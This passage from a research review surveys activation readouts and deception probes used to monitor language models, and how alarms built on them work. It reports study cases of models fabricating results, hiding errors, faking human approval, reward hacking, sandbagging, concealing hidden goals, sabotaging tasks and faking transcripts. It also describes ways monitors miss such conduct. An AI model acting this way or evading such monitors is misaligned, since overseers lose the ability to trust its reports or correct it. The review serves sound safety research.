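| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and didn't mention it | hiding, secret | Before the output arrived, then just after |
| Had a second agent approve its action and passed this off as human approval | fake, fraud, unsafe | As it wrote the message, then as it acted |

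Anyone who reads these transcripts can see the misconduct without a lens, but the readout adds some evidence about whether the model recognised what it was doing. A model that reports a nonexistent bug may have made an honest mistake, but that is less likely if the lens shows "fake" as the model starts to add the bug. The lens showed "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception, though probably only shortly before, since the model then wavered between the fabrication and another real attempt. Gurnee and colleagues take "realistic" to mean that the model wanted its false scores to look plausible, an aim not stated in the surrounding text.

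The tool case is weaker. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, so it can't refer to a decision to conceal the wrong output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, and "secret" may have the same source.

The lens was more useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, where it suggested an explanation that the transcript did not. An auditing agent invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, then returned invented news that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model didn't mention this news and described made-up research progress instead. It might have done this to protect Anthropic. But while the model was reading the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection (text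 planted to manipulate it). Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this on a first reading. It would explain why the model ignored the news, but not why it made up research progress.

He thinks the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. He is less impressed by the four Opus 4.6 cases because he suspects a monitor looking for such words would raise many false alarms.

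### Two models with implanted objectives

In the audits, nobody knew independently what the model had intended. Model organisms avoid part of this problem, because researchers know what they trained the model to do.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had built a model that exploits flaws in coding tests. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing such exploits. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which the model learned to use the exploits and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training then made it behave well in chat but only partly fixed its behaviour in coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues compared versions saved after each of these three stages with a baseline that had gone through none.

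The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the lens's top ten at the start of the response. One request was for a function that checks credit card numbers. When they made the response begin with "I", the baseline's readout at that token contained words like "code" and "request", while the readouts of the other three versions contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". Across all 40 requests, the baseline showed essentially no such words. In the other versions, these words were already common after document training, became more common after reinforcement learning, and declined somewhat after safety training.

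Marks and colleagues had trained the other model to believe that the reward models scoring its answers during training had fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to tailor its answers to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on three kinds of prompt: neutral prompts (such as "What is 17 times 23?"), prompts where a known bias applies (such as a request for a banana bread recipe), and questions about the model itself.

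"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words at the start of the response on all three kinds of prompt, most often where a bias applied. They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared when the logit lens was applied to the trained model at the same positions, so the Jacobian lens clearly helps here. The researchers knew which two words to count, but an auditor who didn't would probably still have become curious on seeing them in a readout about multiplication.

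Nanda calls this result very impressive, because finding the hidden objective had originally taken many researchers a while. But he warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, which would make its flaw easier to detect than one that arose naturally.

### Plan, association or self-description

Words like "secretly" at the start of an answer could mean the model plans to deceive in this answer. They could also reflect an association between coding requests and words about cheating, learned from training on documents about cheating. Or they could mean the model represents itself as a deceptive assistant, regardless of what it is about to do.

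The words "reward" and "bias" look most like self-description, since they appeared alongside "ai", "assistant" and "bot". The model can't be planning to exploit a multiplication question, because there is nothing in it to exploit. In the banana bread recipe, a readout of "chocolate" before the list of ingredients would be better evidence of a plan.

The deception words in the coding model seem to be partly an association, since they appeared after the document training, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. They were also strong whether or not the prompt included a test the model could cheat on, whereas a plan to cheat should depend on there being such a test. However, their rise and later decline roughly follow the model's behaviour. They were strongest at the word "I", which Gurnee and colleagues suggest may mean that the model ties the disposition to its own identity.

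Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a similar ambiguity in behaviour. A dog may whine at the door because it wants its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or only because whining has led to play in the garden before. If it keeps whining when its owner is visibly sceptical, the behaviour is probably a conditioned response. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing what it would gain from deceiving, or what the other party already knows. If "secretly" stayed in the readout when there was nobody to deceive, the word would probably not reflect a plan.

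A readout can also reflect a reaction that the model doesn't act on. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then began its answer with the option it had liked less. Right after that choice, the lens showed "BUT" far more strongly than when they began with the option it preferred, which could suggest that the model was about to object. Yet in 88% of cases it argued for the option it had been given.

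Ablation can show whether a standing readout affects behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without interruptions. In 27 transcripts where an agent had invented a bug, they asked for a progress report and scored the report's dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the average to 0.22, but doing the same to the original model had no effect.

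These words carry a trained disposition that changes what the model does, though they aren't a plan for any particular report. Removing "fake" and "secretly" from the coding model and counting how often it still cheats would show whether the same is true of that model.

### Deception probes

A probe gives a single score for deception, so nobody has to notice a suspicious word in a list. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential linear probe in 2025. They showed a model statements of fact under instructions to be honest or to deceive, and trained a classifier to tell the resulting activations apart. They scored each reply by averaging over its tokens, and set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary replies would exceed it. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

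Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work and found that the released code set the threshold using scores for single tokens instead of averages for whole replies. Correcting this lowered the share caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

They also fine-tuned 13 Qwen models to test whether such detectors work on models that learned to lie in training. One of these models believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine grammar when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning states the belief, which is evidence that the denial is a lie rather than a memorised phrase.

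The table compares three detectors on these models and on models instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUROC, instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| A probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
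| The model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance on the trained models, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still ranks a lie above an honest reply three times out of four, so part of the loss comes from a threshold that no longer suits the model. The probe did just as badly when Cooney and colleagues instructed, rather than trained, a model to keep the user's gender secret, so training isn't the only cause. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened that probe.

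One direction may not be enough to capture deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe to recognise deceptive arguments and removed the direction it found. They found about 20 usable directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion, though some may reflect the style of deceptive arguments. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and recommends separate ones for different types of deception, which raised AUROC by 0.108 on average.

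Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead trained larger probes on much more varied data. Their 163,016 transcripts are labelled by whether the model states something that earlier text shows to be false. Their strongest designs combine activations from several layers and many tokens. To score a reply, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in each possible answer, and compare the results:

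contrast = probe score after "Yes" − probe score after "No"

If the model lied, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, so the contrast should be high. Taking the difference removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. They counted a step as positive only once the agent had begun the side task, so an earlier alarm would have counted as false. The test therefore measures how well a probe detects sabotage in progress, not an intention to commit it.

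A deception probe may also recognise deceptive text rather than an intention to deceive. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified reports by Gemini agents. The probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. Those activations can't contain Gemini's private intentions, so the probe must have relied on how GLM-4.7-Flash represented the deceptive text. Despite this AUROC, the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

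Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled out this explanation in one experiment by keeping the visible text the same. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. They then tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of these, 0.81 and 0.83 on two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at math. However, a much simpler measure, how much more probability the model assigns to a confession than to a denial, did about equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The activations clearly contain information about the hidden goals, but detecting those goals may not require a probe.

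One of the eight models shows that a probe can miss a goal the model pursues only some of the time. It steers users who ask about renting graphics cards towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt marks them as enterprise customers. When these customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. It caught only 2% when free users asked, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have had almost no warning. Training had kept the model close to its original behaviour with free users, so Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest it may not believe it has the goal when talking with them.

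## How well a readout works as a warning

Most results so far measure how well a readout separates examples whose labels researchers already know. To use readouts as warnings, people also have to decide which ones should raise an alarm and what to do when that happens. A readout that ranks examples well can still make a poor alarm, especially when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare.

### From a readout to an alarm

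Suppose we want to know when an agent suspects that it is being tested. An alarm for this needs five steps:

1. Compute a score at each layer and token, such as the lens's log probability for "fictional" compared with unrelated words, or the output of a probe.
2. Combine the layers, for example by averaging over the middle ones.
3. Combine the tokens into one score for the reply or the task.
4. Compare this score with a threshold chosen in advance.
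5. Act on a flag by stopping the model, asking a second model to check, or putting the case in a queue for a person.

The third step involves a trade-off. Say a transcript of 1,000 tokens scores 0.9 at ten tokens and 0.1 everywhere else. Its average is 0.108, lower than that of a harmless transcript scoring 0.12 throughout. Taking the maximum would catch the ten tokens, but a single odd token anywhere would be enough to cause a false alarm.

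A compromise is to average over a short window of tokens, or to let a small network learn how to combine them. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, has only about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. They trained it to detect help with cyberattacks, using a separate label for each short stretch of a session. Compared with a single label per session, these labels made the probe better at locating the harm but worse at telling whether a session contained any.

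The threshold should come from harmless cases that played no part in training the detector. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how many we need. Suppose we set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is still above α is then at most

(1 − α)^m

To keep this chance below 5%, we need 59 cases for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The cases have to be independent, so a hundred tokens from one conversation count as one case. Even with enough cases, the threshold may be so high that the alarm never catches anything.

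We also have to decide whether to count false alarms per check or per task. If a detector checks a harmless task n times, and each check independently has a probability p of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, this is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Checks within one task are usually correlated, which tends to lower these figures, but an agent's user could still be interrupted on far more than 5% of harmless tasks.

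### When real cases are rare

Three rates describe an alarm at a given threshold:

true-positive rate = real cases flagged / all real cases

false-positive rate = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases

precision = real cases flagged / all cases flagged

The AUC measures how well the score ranks cases, regardless of which threshold is chosen. Precision depends on how common real cases are, but the AUC and the other two rates don't.

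The audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 show how much this matters. Out of about 94,000 positions, the autoencoder flagged 198 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. Suppose these were exactly the real cases, and that another detector caught 80% of them:

| Assumed false-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 158 | 9,380 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 158 | 938 | 14% |
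| 0.1% | 158 | 94 | 63% |

All the rates in this example are assumed, and the 198 flags come from a decoder that makes mistakes of its own. The lower rows are optimistic, because raising a real detector's threshold to avoid false alarms makes it miss more true cases.

An AUC can make a detector look much better than it is. A yes-or-no detector that catches 80% of real cases with 10% false alarms has an AUC of 0.85. That is close to the 0.853 that Gurnee and colleagues measured for their two-word lens score, though the lens score need not have those same rates. Their sample had three unflagged positions for every flagged one. The yes-or-no detector would have a precision of about 73% on that sample, but across all the transcripts it would raise 59 false flags for every true one.

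Whether a precision of 1.7% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It is too low if every flag interrupts a person. But if a flag only prompts a second model to look more closely, that model has to check about 9,500 positions instead of 94,000. If we start from the 1% row and the second check confirms 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 143 true and 47 false flags remain, a precision of 75%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both read the same activations.

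### High AUC, weak alarm

Gao tested how well this works by setting thresholds on one set of harmless cases and applying them to new data. One task was to recognise high-stakes requests. Another was to predict, before the reply began, whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. A third, using AgentDojo, was to predict whether a Qwen agent would follow a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it had just read.

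| Task | AUC | Caught, 5% false-alarm budget | Caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |

The figures for the first two tasks come from detectors that combine activations with the text. The last row, for a probe on averaged activations, somewhat exaggerates the mismatch because its AUC is for single attempts, while the other two columns treat ten attempts at the same task as one case. There were also only 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. Still, someone choosing a detector by its AUC would have chosen this one, which caught none of the 38 at the stricter budget.

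Two other detectors on the same task instead raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to keep the false alarm rate at 10%, but the rates on new data were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the new cases resembled the old ones.

On the refusal task, Gao also tried training a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms. At the 5% budget it did worse. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so it illustrates the problem but is not a tested remedy.

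### Does looking inside beat reading the text?

Once a model's weights are fixed, the text it has read completely determines its activations. As Gao points out, an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power, the full text and knowledge of how this particular model behaves would therefore gain nothing from a readout of those activations. Real monitors lack some of these things. A text monitor may not have access to the model's reasoning, and when two models write the same denial and only one is lying, a monitor can't tell which one from that text.

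Few tests have compared the Jacobian lens with simple text baselines. A forum comment under Nanda's public review describes one, with criteria fixed in advance, on a model known to sometimes follow hints without mentioning them. On new data the lens scored 0.746 (presumably an AUC) and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the commenter had required. As a control, the commenter gave each label to a matching prompt without the hint, and the lens scored 0.591. The commenter calls this chance, but the interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies just above 0.5, so the questions themselves may account for a little of the lens's score. A single forum comment can't settle how the lens compares with text baselines, but in this test word counts matched much of its score.

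Trained probes have done better. In Gao's experiments, adding activations to a word-based detector of high-stakes requests raised the share caught at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. For refusals, where the text detector also used a 14-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 61% to 72%. Activations did not improve detection of planted instructions. The text detector and a probe on the last token's activation each caught two of the 38 cases.

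In the largest comparison, Alfano and colleagues tested their probe against several language models that read the text. The table shows the results for one of these, the open model Kimi K3. The researchers set all thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set would raise an alarm.

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful stretches caught in long agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
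| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe clearly outperformed the three language models on the long sessions, which resemble its training data. On isolated requests, all three models did better than the probe when false alarms had to stay low. In 3,217 coding sessions, the probe raised about 18 false alarms and Kimi K3 raised one, though Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token.

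The probe leads partly because it was trained on about a million labelled stretches of text, while Kimi K3 worked from a written policy. A language model produced the labels by reading the text and answering a series of questions about each stretch. The correct answers therefore come from a slower reading of the text, and the result shows that a small probe can beat a single quick reading. It provides little evidence about how well a probe detects conclusions that never appear in the text.

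The advantage shrinks further without labelled data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes and the best text monitors had similar AUCs for detecting sabotage by agents. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where their best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that served the hidden task than Kimi K3 did. They withheld the agent's reasoning from the text monitors because they expect future models to reveal less in it, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that can read the reasoning.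 They also used the test data to choose each threshold, for probes and text monitors alike, so the false-positive rate on new data may differ from 1%.

Written reasoning can be very informative while it remains available. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Henry also notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. A score computed from activations while the agents ran would have been harder to alter afterwards, but the published reports give no sign that anyone computed one.

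### Why a readout misses things

A lens can miss behaviour so well practised that the model no longer uses the directions the lens reads, as when the model broke lines at the right width. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a rough idea of how much lies outside these directions. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features, and at most about 15% of the features at any layer lined up closely with a few lens words without simply promoting the next token. Many of the others seem to be bookkeeping that an overseer can do without, such as a feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation. But a harmful habit might be just as hard to see if training had made it equally routine. A probe could still find the habit if someone had thought to collect examples of it for training the probe.

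An alarm can also miss a concept simply because the model's vocabulary has no single token for it. If "blackmail" takes two tokens, an alarm set to trigger when that word appears in the Jacobian lens would never go off. Setting it to trigger on "black" instead would cause a false alarm at every mention of the colour.

A list of words also doesn't show who is doing what to whom. "Leverage", "scandal" and "threatening" could come from a model that is planning blackmail or from one that is about to warn the victim. Both may set off the alarm, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred harmless lists may well dismiss one that reflects a real blackmail plan. Free-text decoders can state the relation, but it may be fabricated.

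Unfamiliar inputs can affect both the score and the threshold. In Gao's agent tests, with a false-alarm budget of 5%, the text detector's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that involved the messaging service Slack. Every case it caught was also a Slack task. Alfano and colleagues found that real deployment data was harder for their probe than synthetic attacks. They also found that both probes and language models became less accurate later in long sessions, though the content there also differed.

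The Jacobian lens may have a related weakness. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the lens's average. The learned weights in their J++ lens mostly discard the clusters of activations that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out words that show up for no good reason. In their tests, it found intermediate conclusions more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens.

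A model may also have a harmful goal only in some situations, as the Bird Labs model did with enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that testing before release can miss a risk if the relevant persona never becomes active. Training a model against a monitor, or against anything that correlates with the monitor's score, can also weaken the monitor.

### How much time a flag gives

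Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, and a flag appears 200 tokens before the model issues a command. That leaves four seconds, which may be enough for a second model to check the case but not for a person.

An automatic block needs much less warning. In Alfano and colleagues' system, users receive each token only after the probe has scored it. A flag on the last token of a command could then still come in time, as long as the command can't run before the score arrives. The system could also hold a flagged command until someone has reviewed it, but this is practical only if false alarms are rare. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent service that handles 10,000 harmless tasks a day would hold up 100 of them. Holding output for review makes more sense for actions that nobody can undo, like deleting a database, than for drafts that a person will read anyway.

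How early the flag comes depends on what reveals the behaviour. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam, most of the flags came before the answer began, because the request itself was suspicious. If the system had blocked everything the probe flagged by the end of the response, the attackers' success rate would have fallen from 8.27% to 0.56%. But these were recorded attacks, and attackers who knew about the probe could have adapted. Even without adaptation, at least one attack got past the probe for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours.

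Sabotage that comes from the model may give no such early sign. Hollinsworth and colleagues put their follow-up question to the probe after each tool call, when the agent has already chosen its action. A flag can stop that action only if the system holds the call while the probe runs. Otherwise, the flag can only prevent the next step or mark the episode for review.

### What monitoring costs

Reading activations takes little extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway. Gao found that saving one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% slowdown for eight simultaneous requests, not counting the probe itself.

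Running a probe on every token takes more compute. Alfano and colleagues served Beam to 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs. When the probe shared one of these GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because there was 25% more hardware. At this scale, sharing a GPU looks like the better choice unless the delay matters a great deal.

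Free-text decoders take too much compute to run at every position, but a score that takes less compute could select positions for them. With the assumed 1% false-alarm rate, the audit transcripts would need about 1,100 descriptions instead of 94,000. However, the decoder would not run on any cases the score missed.

### Use by AI companies

Companies use activation readouts to investigate models and to monitor them in operation. An investigator can check a doubtful reading with other experiments, but a readout that triggers an automatic block has to be right nearly every time.

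Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They also gave the autoencoders to automated agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. Jack Lindsey writes in his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme, that his team at Anthropic monitors production models' neural activity for signs of deception, manipulation or awareness of being tested as part of its audits.

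So far, live monitoring with probes seems to be used mainly to catch misuse. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected problems earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. But Alfano and colleagues note that probes alone have tended to be less accurate than language models, so developers often use a probe as a first filter and a language model as a second check. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens, which is closer to reading a model's own intentions than detecting a harmful request is.

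Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes, code reviews and blocking classifiers. An activation readout could serve either purpose, though there is much better evidence for using it to block misuse than to block hidden plans.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this work high priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. This judgement about what overseers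 will need doesn't show that the present methods are reliable enough.
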